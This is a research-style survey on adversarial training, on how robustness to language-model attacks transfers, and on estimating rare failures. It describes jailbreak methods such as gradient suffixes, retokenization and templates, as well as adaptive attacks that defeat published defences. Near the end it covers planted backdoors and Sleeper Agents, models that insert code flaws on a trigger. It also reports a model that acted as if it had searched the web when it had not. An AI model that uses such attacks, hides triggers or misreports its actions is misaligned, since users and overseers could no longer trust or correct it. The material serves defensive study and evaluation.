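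A held-out test should also measure performance on harmless prompts. One published detector caught every attack in Akhi's test, but it also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. About two thirds of the prompts in this test were attacks, so labeling every prompt malicious would have given 66% accuracy. It would also have given an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 79.5, higher than the 77.9 for Akhi's classifier.

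### Four degrees of novelty

Held-out attacks can differ from the training attacks in several ways. From the least new to the most, they might be:

1. The same attack, run for longer.
2. A different search algorithm that makes the same kind of change.
3. The same kind of change in a different part of the text.
4. A different kind of change, such as inserting a sentence when training covered only swapped words.

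The order is only a rough guide, since a much stronger algorithm can do more damage than a small shift in position. Howe and colleagues tested the first three on the same set of models, so those three can be compared.

### Moving the attack from the end of the text to the front

The models were classifiers from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). The six tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, deciding which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless, and checking whether two passwords matched. The researchers ran all six tasks on Pythia and some of them on Qwen2.5.

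Training used the greedy coordinate gradient attack, which added ten tokens to the end of each text. Each round added 200 attacked texts to a pool. The number of attacked texts among the 1,000 training examples rose from 200 in the first round to 800 in the fourth and stayed there. From then on, the researchers favoured recent and difficult attacked texts. They increased the attack from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon found almost no failures. The largest models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, to keep the total computation similar.

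After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, so the models had not become robust by giving every text the same answer.

The protection held at every model size when the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum in training, but doubling the steps is a modest increase. Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets can make adversarial training look much better than it is. When they attacked a trained search model, the benefit of training looked much larger with a budget of about 8,000 altered texts per attack than with one of about 131,000.

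Howe and colleagues next tested the models with BEAST, an algorithm not used in training. It builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step. Models of all sizes resisted BEAST roughly in proportion to how well they resisted the training attack. BEAST was weaker than the training attack, so this was a fairly easy test.

Transfer was harder in the reverse direction. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on endings made of random tokens and then tested them with the gradient attack, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained little. The researchers suspect that the small models learned a simple rule, such as treating strange endings as a sign of an attack, and that the large models needed harder examples to improve.

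The researchers then moved the ten tokens to a new position, 90% of the way through the text, or about 20 words before the end of a 200-word email. Large models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. The results also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters resisted the moved attack on spam but not on the much harder task of comparing chatbot conversations.

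No model, including the largest, was reliably protected when the added tokens came at the front. This test ran only once for each model because attacking the front takes a lot of computation. These models read from left to right, so an attacker who changes only the ending can reuse the calculations for everything before it. Changing the front means redoing the calculations for the whole text.

The same property may help explain the failure. Tokens added at the end don't change the model's representation of the original text, so the model can learn to rely on what it computed before those tokens. This no longer helps when the tokens come at the front, where they can affect the representation of every later word. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer could do so by training one model on attacks at the front and another on attacks at the end, then comparing what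 each learns to ignore.

### The cost to each side

Robustness also depends on how long the attacker keeps searching. Howe and colleagues therefore plotted D, the computation spent on adversarial training, against A, the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

$$A=c\,D^{\,s}$$

where c is a constant for each model size. If the defender doubles D, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of 2ˢ. With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double spending too. The slopes on the spam task were below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker. At a slope of 0.5, for instance, doubling the training raises the cost of attack by only 41%. An attacker who doubles spending at the same time can then do better than 2%. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from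 the one in training.

But the curves for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so a given amount of training bought more protection. Howe and colleagues conjecture that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually cost more than defending it. The ratio of the two costs shows what this would take:

$$\frac{A}{D}=c\,D^{\,s-1}$$

For any one model, the ratio falls as training increases. At a slope of 0.5, quadrupling D halves the ratio. The defender would gain the advantage only if c grew fast enough with model size to outweigh that fall.

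This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. Equal computation is also an arbitrary break-even point, since the defender trains the model once and the attacker needs more computation for each input. The attack used in training was computationally heavy. Howe and colleagues note that perturbing a model's internal vectors takes less computation, which could shift the slopes in the defender's favour.

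Size helps much less without adversarial training, so developers can't expect a model to be robust just because it is bigger. On the spam task, the gradient attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million when neither had been adversarially trained. Tamber and colleagues tested three published reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that inserted sentences fooled the larger ones more often. To their knowledge, none of the three had gone through adversarial training, so the result doesn't contradict the conjecture.

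### Spam with look-alike letters

Howe and colleagues always added tokens, while Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) varied the type of edit in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They trained a BERT spam filter on two attacks, inserting random letters and inserting invisible characters, and held out seven others. They compared it with a filter trained on every kind of visible and invisible edit in the study.

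Two of the held-out attacks exploit how computers encode text. One replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The other adds control codes that change the order in which a phone displays characters. The researchers classed the remaining five as ordinary edits to words, along with inserting letters.

The table shows the percentage of altered spam messages that each filter caught. The last column applies the formula above to their results.

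| Held-out attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 50% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 94% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 92% |
| Symbols such as "0" for "o" | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | over 100% |
| Replaced words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | over 100% |
| Reordered characters | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 66% |
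| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 66% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness is "class-bounded". On the five ordinary edits, the filter trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the fully trained one. The gap was 4.0 points for reordered characters and 19.8 for look-alike letters.

The size of the gaps is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The untrained filter already caught at least 94% of the messages with ordinary edits, so little protection could transfer and the gaps for those edits could not be large. Training on other attacks helped by far the most against look-alike letters, with a gain of 38 points. The filter also achieved a larger share of the possible gain on look-alike letters than on added spaces, although the figure for spaces is based on fewer than twenty messages.

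The number of messages that still get through matters more to a spammer than these shares. About 20% of the messages with look-alike letters got past the filter trained on two attacks, compared with 0.5% for the fully trained one. The researchers also sent altered messages between real phones. Look-alike letters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone, but the sending app corrupted the reordering codes before the message left the phone. Spammers can therefore use the attack with the 19.8-point gap, but not the one with the 4.0-point gap.

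The boundary between the classes is also questionable. Invisible characters were part of the training data and also exploit text encoding. In their list of attacks, the researchers group them with look-alike letters and reordering as "imperceptible". If that grouping defined the classes, the largest gap would be within a class. A claim that robustness stays within a class is hard to test unless the researcher fixes the classes before seeing the results.

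The held-out comparison also covers only spam, so a filter that flagged every message would score 100% in every row. For the fully trained filter, Salman and colleagues do report the share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged, which rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages were spam, about one flagged message in 18 would be legitimate before adversarial training, and about one in seven afterwards.

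### Swapped tokens and inserted sentences

Tamber and colleagues ran a broader comparison on three kinds of model that score texts. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers sort those passages, and reward models rate chatbot replies. Failure is easy to define for all three, because a bad text should not outscore a good one and irrelevant additions should not raise a score.

For most of the attacks, the researchers built this rule directly into the training loss:

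$$L_{\text{total}}=L+w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

L is the ordinary loss, s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score after the attack, and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is 0.25w if an edit raises a score from 2.0 to 2.5, and zero if it lowers the score.

One training method used HotFlip's gradient-guided token swaps, another perturbed the embeddings, and a third inserted unrelated sentences. A combined version used all three along with simple typing errors. The table shows how often an inserted sentence raised a text's score, and how many swap steps an attacker needed on average to make a bad text score higher than a good one. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, and a higher average means a more robust model.

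| Training | Reranker: insertions that worked | Reranker: steps of swaps | Reward model: insertions that worked | Reward model: steps of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 62 | 2.33% | 94 |
| Token swaps | 21.8% | 178 | 2.04% | 258 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 20.1% | 76 | 1.99% | 123 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.20% | 52 | 0.03% | 142 |
| Combined | 0.32% | 151 | 0.03% | 272 |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of steps a swap attack needed to defeat either the reward model or the reranker, but hardly affected attacks that inserted sentences. Training on perturbed embeddings didn't reliably help against insertions either. After training on inserted sentences, the reward model took about 50% more steps to defeat with swaps, a bigger gain than it got from training on perturbed embeddings, but the reranker became slightly easier to defeat.

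A single measure of distance between attacks can't explain this, because the distance from swaps to insertions is the same in both directions. Learning to ignore irrelevant material may also help a reward model ignore odd tokens, while learning about odd tokens may not help it with a fluent sentence on the wrong subject. But that wouldn't explain the reranker.

The combined training gave strong protection against both attacks, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The average score on those tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. But both kinds of attack were in the training data, so these results show that one model can learn several defences, not that training on varied attacks protects against a new kind.

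A second experiment came closer to that. A chatbot in training can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which amounts to an attack that the reward model never trained on. Tamber and colleagues trained one group of chatbots with an ordinary reward model and a second group with one that had gone through the combined training. A language model acting as judge preferred the second group's answers in 46% of comparisons and the first group's in 40% to 43%, depending on the settings. The second group also drifted less from its original behaviour. The gain was small but statistically significant, and exploiting a reward model's mistakes in this way is quite unlike the attacks used in the combined training.

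### A missing starting point

Some studies report only how robust a model is after adversarial training. *destroR* tested five Bangla sentiment classifiers on four datasets after training them on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on all its attack families together. The strongest attack was BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, uses a language model to suggest replacement words. BAE succeeded in 56.2% of cases after training on paraphrases, 54.8% after training on back-translations and 51.7% after training on all the attack families.

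Training on everything therefore did best, by a few points and with a single random seed. But these figures can't show whether adversarial training helped, because that depends on how often BAE succeeded before training. At a starting rate of 80%, all three versions would be clear improvements, while at 52%, two of them would have made the models worse and the third would have achieved almost nothing.

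The paper concludes that training on one attack also lowers the success of others, but showing this requires a matching test of the untrained models, which the paper acknowledges is still under way. BAE succeeded against MuRIL, a model trained on many Indian languages, in 40.2% of cases, and against BanglishBERT in 64.2%. Without results for the untrained models, we can't tell whether MuRIL benefited more from adversarial training or was more robust from the start.

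Also, no human checked whether the altered sentences kept their sentiment. In one of the paper's examples, a paraphrase counted as successful had changed the sentence's meaning.

### Does robustness stay within a class of changes?

The failures against changes at the front of the text, inserted sentences and encoded injections suggest that a model learns to resist little beyond the kinds of change it saw in training. In other experiments, resistance carried over much more widely.

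In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied an attack that changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its characters. Any text can be split in many ways, but a model normally sees only one of them. An attacker who controls the split can search for one that makes the model comply with a harmful request despite its training to refuse. On OLMo-2-7B, an open model, this worked for 40% of 200 requests. The researchers then trained the model to respond to prompts with altered splits as it had responded to the normal versions, and the success rate fell to 2%.

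The trained model also resisted misspellings, which it had not seen in training. Changing eight random characters made the original model answer 19.5% of harmful requests that it otherwise refused. After training, the figure was at most 1%. The refusal rate for harmless requests hardly changed, from 6.5% to 6.8%, though the model became somewhat more likely to refuse those with misspellings. A typo and a different division into tokens look unrelated to a reader, but they are similar inputs to the model because both break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Grouping edits by how they look to people may therefore be the wrong way to predict whether resistance to one kind of edit will carry over to another.

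The same training did not reliably protect against added endings. Training to match the model's output probabilities raised BEAST's success on two of the three models tested, while training to match the internal activations at the end of the prompt lowered it on all three. Both versions used the same prompts with the same changes, so robustness to attacks left out of training depends on the training objective as well as on the attacks in the data.

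Llama-3.2-3B became easier to attack when Wolf and colleagues trained it to match output probabilities on fewer distinct prompts, and extra divisions of the remaining prompts didn't make up for the loss. Training that matched activations throughout the answer was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports even wider transfer. Its defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the harmful examples in training were undisguised requests, the defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and gradient-guided prompts to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, so the first version did not match the second by refusing more requests overall. However, a particular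 attack could still succeed often despite the high average rejection rate.

Training may protect against unseen attacks more easily when the attacks are jailbreaks, because the model already refuses the plain request. It only has to learn to recognise that request in disguise, and strengthening the existing refusal could work against many disguises at once. A reranker has no such existing response to an irrelevant sentence. This can't be the full explanation, because BEAST is also a jailbreak, and some of the training by Wolf and colleagues made BEAST more effective.

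Training on more varied attacks seems to help when the variety adds new strategies. *CHASE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without giving it any templates. Defenders trained on the attacker's rewrites resisted a broader range of attacks than defenders trained on fixed templates. Three rounds of this training reduced attack success by 76% on average, with smaller gains each round. PIPETTE's defenders, trained on a wider range of strategies, also did better on attacks left out of their training. *CHASE* presents its result as the first of its kind, arguing that earlier methods trained and tested on the same family of attack. This is unfair to Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained on perturbed embeddings and tested on three attacks that used ordinary text.

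Larger models and more varied training can therefore widen the protection, but none of these results lets a developer predict which new attacks it will cover. Larger models coped when the added tokens moved a short way from the end, but even the largest failed when the tokens moved to the front. It is safer to assume that a new type of change will defeat the model until someone has tested it. Akhi's study, which used 24 extra examples, suggests that fixing a known weakness can take little additional data. But once a developer adds a held-out attack to the training data, that attack can no longer test how the model handles unseen attacks, and the developer has to find another.

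## What it shows when a search finds no more failures

If the latest attack finds nothing after several rounds of attack and retraining, the model may have few failures left. Or the attack may have been too weak to find those that remain, or they may be of a kind that it could not produce however long it ran.

Both problems occur in practice. Redwood's three rounds of attacks missed a blatant failure that one researcher later found with the same tool. Gradient suffixes rarely worked against a model trained on perturbed embeddings, but their low success rate did not indicate how often prompts from a diffusion model would work.

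Running the same attack for longer can show that the original search was too weak, but finding failures that the attack cannot produce requires a different attack. A developer can also test the search by running it on a model with known failures. If it misses most of them, finding no failures in another model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether an automated audit at OpenAI could find a failure that was already known. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model. The researchers later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that it would have caught the problem before release. They call this limited evidence of the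 audit's sensitivity because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

### More effort after every round

Each rerun of an attack against a retrained model should use more effort than the last, because training tends to remove the failures that are easiest to find. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares this with construction, where engineers may design a building to withstand five times its maximum load. A developer who expects attackers to make 1,000 attempts could test with 5,000. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can also switch methods. Casper suggests stressing the model with small changes to its internal activations or parameters, which ordinary users can't make.

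In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

*Risk Under Pressure* plots attack success against the computation used, because a success rate alone doesn't show how much work an attack took. It tested ten open models with the greedy coordinate gradient method, PAIR, and eight fixed templates such as role-play and base64 encoding. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. The requests came from two benchmarks of 200 and 100 harmful behaviours, and a language model judged the answers.

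A gradient step takes far more computation than a template step. Both require generating and judging an answer, but a gradient step also takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes over the prompt.

The table shows results on the 200 behaviours. "Computation" is the average number of arithmetic operations per behaviour, in trillions, that an attack needed to succeed on half of the behaviours. "Success" is the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

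| Model | Gradient suffix: computation | Success | Templates: computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Tulu3-8B, after supervised training | never reached half | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, after two further stages | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached half | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
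| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

Attacks with gradient suffixes needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest one. The templates needed only 2.8 times as much and still succeeded on nearly every behaviour. A developer who ran only the gradient attack would greatly overestimate how much a model's size protects it.

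A developer has to repeat the search after further training, even when that training has nothing to do with attacks. In Tulu3, for example, two further stages of ordinary training raised the templates' success rate from 50% to 90%. Extra safety training of Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but made the gradient attack more successful.

### Reading the curve

If the attack's success rate is still rising when the test ends, more effort would probably find more failures. A rate that has levelled off is harder to interpret, because the model may resist the remaining requests or the attack may have no useful options left.

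In one experiment, *Risk Under Pressure* optimised suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. Their success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15%. This plateau probably reflects the limits of the search rather than the robustness of the model, because another attack, PAIR, succeeded on 98% of behaviours against Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same series. The researchers did not run PAIR on Qwen3-8B, but it would be surprising if it did no better there than the transferred suffixes.

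With little computation, PAIR succeeded less often against the original Qwen3-4B than against the version with extra safety training, but with more computation it succeeded more often against the original. A test at only one budget could therefore make either model look more robust.

An average over all requests can also make a model look much more resistant than it is to some kinds of request. For the safety-trained model, the computation needed to reach 50% success with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment among the hardest and cybercrime among the easiest.

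These curves cover only the low-compute end of the range. Ten steps is few for a gradient attack; Howe and colleagues used up to 128. *Risk Under Pressure* also included no attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

### What a clean sample rules out

Random probes cannot replace a search for the worst case, but they do allow a calculation. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent, randomly drawn inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

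$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 probes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, all 3,000 probes would pass less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be well below 0.1%, and the 95% is not the probability that the bound is right for this particular model.

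A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles 10 million queries a day. To bound the average at one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million probes with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the developer runs the test once. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes a test of 3,000 probes about 5% of the time by luck. Suppose the developer retrains up to 20 times without improving the model, tests each version on new probes, and stops at the first clean run. The chance that one of the versions passes is 64%. A developer who trains until a search finds no failures therefore needs a final, separate test whose result does not decide when to stop.

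For an attacker who makes repeated attempts, the corresponding formula is

$$P(\text{at least one success in }k\text{ tries})=1-(1-q)^k$$

where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This formula gives the 39% chance for 1,000 independent GPT-Red injections at a success rate of 0.05%. With 5,000 tries, the chance is 92%.

### When the probes are alike

A tester might produce 3,000 probes by writing 30 requests and rewording each one 100 times. If the rewordings of a request always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 30 independent probes, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

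Usually the dependence is weaker. A common approximation for groups of m probes whose results have a correlation of ρ is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 probes provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. The bound rises to about 1.1%, which allows roughly 110,000 failures a day in the same service.

The 39% figure can rise or fall if attack attempts depend on each other. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.05% because one task in 2,000 always fails and the rest never do. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen task has a 0.05% chance of success, because repetition doesn't help. An attacker who tries a different random task each time still has a 39% chance.

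An attacker who learns from failed attempts does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success on each try starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 100 failures, the attacker has a 79% chance of succeeding within 500 tries. If the chance stayed at 0.05%, that figure would be 22%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated sampling helps to find failures. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took a single answer to each, choosing the most likely token at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. If every request had the same 1.6% chance of a harmful answer on each sample, the model would have given at least one to practically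 all of them, so the chances must differ widely between requests.

### When someone chooses the input

When a sample of probes contains no failures, the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who doesn't draw inputs at random.

Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in a million samples. For one of the rewordings, the estimate was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates gave harmful answers after fewer samples.

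An attacker who can try a few wordings and keep the best one therefore sees a very different failure rate from a user who asks once. A tester who samples many answers to one wording can miss this difference.

### Counting failures in simulated use

The most realistic probes of ordinary use come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then labelled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over four releases.

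For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the rates measured after release. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was again for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

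Overall, the simulation forecast misbehaviour about as well as a much simpler method, which assumed that each kind would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation did better mainly when the rate changed by at least half. In those cases, it gave the more accurate forecast for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. They also warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on abilities only the new model has.

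### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

A query that has never produced a failure may still have a small chance of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict what will happen with many more queries. They estimate the probability that each test query leads to the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

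Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values, allows only three possible shapes for the extreme end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which gives

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants C and k come from a line fitted to the ten most failure-prone queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. In base 10, −log Q falls from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter each time n grows tenfold. For one query in 10,000, it would be 2.25, or a probability of 0.56%. For one in 100,000, the forecast probability is 2.1%.

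The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

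The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only a single forward pass to calculate, so the same information in different words would not have counted. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

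These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. The method can help a developer judge whether a known family of attacks will succeed at a larger scale, but it can't predict the success of a new family. Retraining also changes the probabilities, so the developer has to measure them again. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that this forecasting method works better on it.

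Angell and colleagues reduced the cost of measuring the probabilities with *importance sampling*. They modified the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this less safe version, and then corrected for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here N is the number of sampled answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 500 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as 1/500 of a failure. The method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's parameters. The estimate would also still be too low if the judge overlooked a kind of harm.

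They also used these estimates to forecast risk on unseen queries, and the forecasts were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random between the test set and the unseen set, so most requests would have had versions in both. The result is therefore little evidence that the forecasts would be reliable for requests on new subjects.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified problem in which they could check the answers. They tested methods for estimating how often small language models with one, two or four layers, given random strings of tokens, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, while each estimation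 method could use only about 65,000.

Two of their methods used importance sampling over inputs. These methods searched for strings that produced the target token, partly with a version of the greedy coordinate gradient method, and corrected for how rare those strings were. Like any attack, they work only if the search finds at least one failure.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate how often a failure occurs without finding one. It splits the model's final internal vector into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 inputs. The token then appears once in a million inputs, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not contain it. But that sample will contain about ten unusual examples of each part. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million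 artificial vectors, about 100 of which would produce the token, so the estimate is correct at one in a million. The estimate will be wrong if the two parts tend to be unusual together, or never are.

On the four-layer model, the better of the two search methods was typically off by a factor of about 5, the decomposition by about 9, and always guessing the best constant by about 14. These errors are somewhat smaller than a developer would get, because the researchers adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

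Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no example and estimated a probability of zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method, which explores the model's internal vectors in stages, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable in a safety audit, because an underestimate can hide a real risk.

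The decomposition interests Wu and Hilton partly because it relates to adversarial training. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output. If the estimate comes from searching for failures, this is essentially ordinary adversarial training. Training on an estimate based on internal vectors could help reduce failures that no search has found. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that code occurs is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers.

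This is still far from useful for a chatbot. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the outputs were single tokens, whereas a harmful answer can take many sentences.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a staged method to full answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' responses. They studied excessively long answers and, for the ten open models, endless repetition.

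For example, a tester might run 100 random prompts and keep the ten with the longest answers. The tester then makes small changes to those ten to produce 100 new prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the ten answers. After three rounds of selecting and changing prompts, 20 of the last 100 answers exceed the chosen limit. The estimated probability is then 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%, after about 400 runs. Direct sampling would need 5,000 runs on average to find one case. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related approach for a single fixed prompt, shifting effort towards the most informative unfinished answers.

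Eshra and colleagues had to invent a distribution of prompts, using another language model to turn random numbers into tokens. The probabilities changed when they used a different model for this step, so they present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often real users will see the behaviour.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Better searches and estimates can still miss failures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could hide a failure that nobody can find by querying the model.

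The construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can attach a string to a message, and anyone can check that the string is genuine, but nobody without the key can feasibly produce one. The developer builds this check into the model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

A tester without the key would need to forge a signature to see any difference between the altered model and the original. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a computer that had tried a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a valid one. The method works on any machine-learning model, including one that has passed every robustness test, and the altered model would pass the same tests.

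The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, mainly that forging signatures is infeasible. It also leaves open whether someone could find the hidden check by examining the model's parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues give a version of the check for certain simpler learning methods that use randomly chosen features, and this version stays hidden even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data.

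Somebody has to build such triggers on purpose, and none of this suggests that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary failures are usually much easier to find, because the model's scores and gradients often show when a search is getting closer. A signature check gives no such hints, since a nearly correct signature fails just like a random one. Still, the theorem shows that no efficient test that relies only on queries can certify a model from an untrusted developer as free of hidden failures.

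### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted much simpler triggers in language models and tried to train them away. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

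Suppose a model misbehaves when it reads a secret phrase or any of ten similar phrases. An attack finds the ten similar phrases but not the secret one. After retraining, the model behaves normally on those ten but still misbehaves on the secret phrase. The next search finds nothing, and the developer may conclude that the behaviour is gone, when retraining has only reduced the number of phrases that trigger it.

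The researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training creates hidden triggers or how common they might be. It also doesn't show that adversarial training always fails to remove them, because the developer could have trained on the real trigger if the attack had found it.

Later work has had some success removing planted triggers without knowing what they were. Casper, who worked on the inner-layer training by Sheshadri and colleagues, described the removal as fairly successful and the results as very encouraging for the sleeper agents problem. But that team knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and a developer searching for an unknown failure wouldn't know that.

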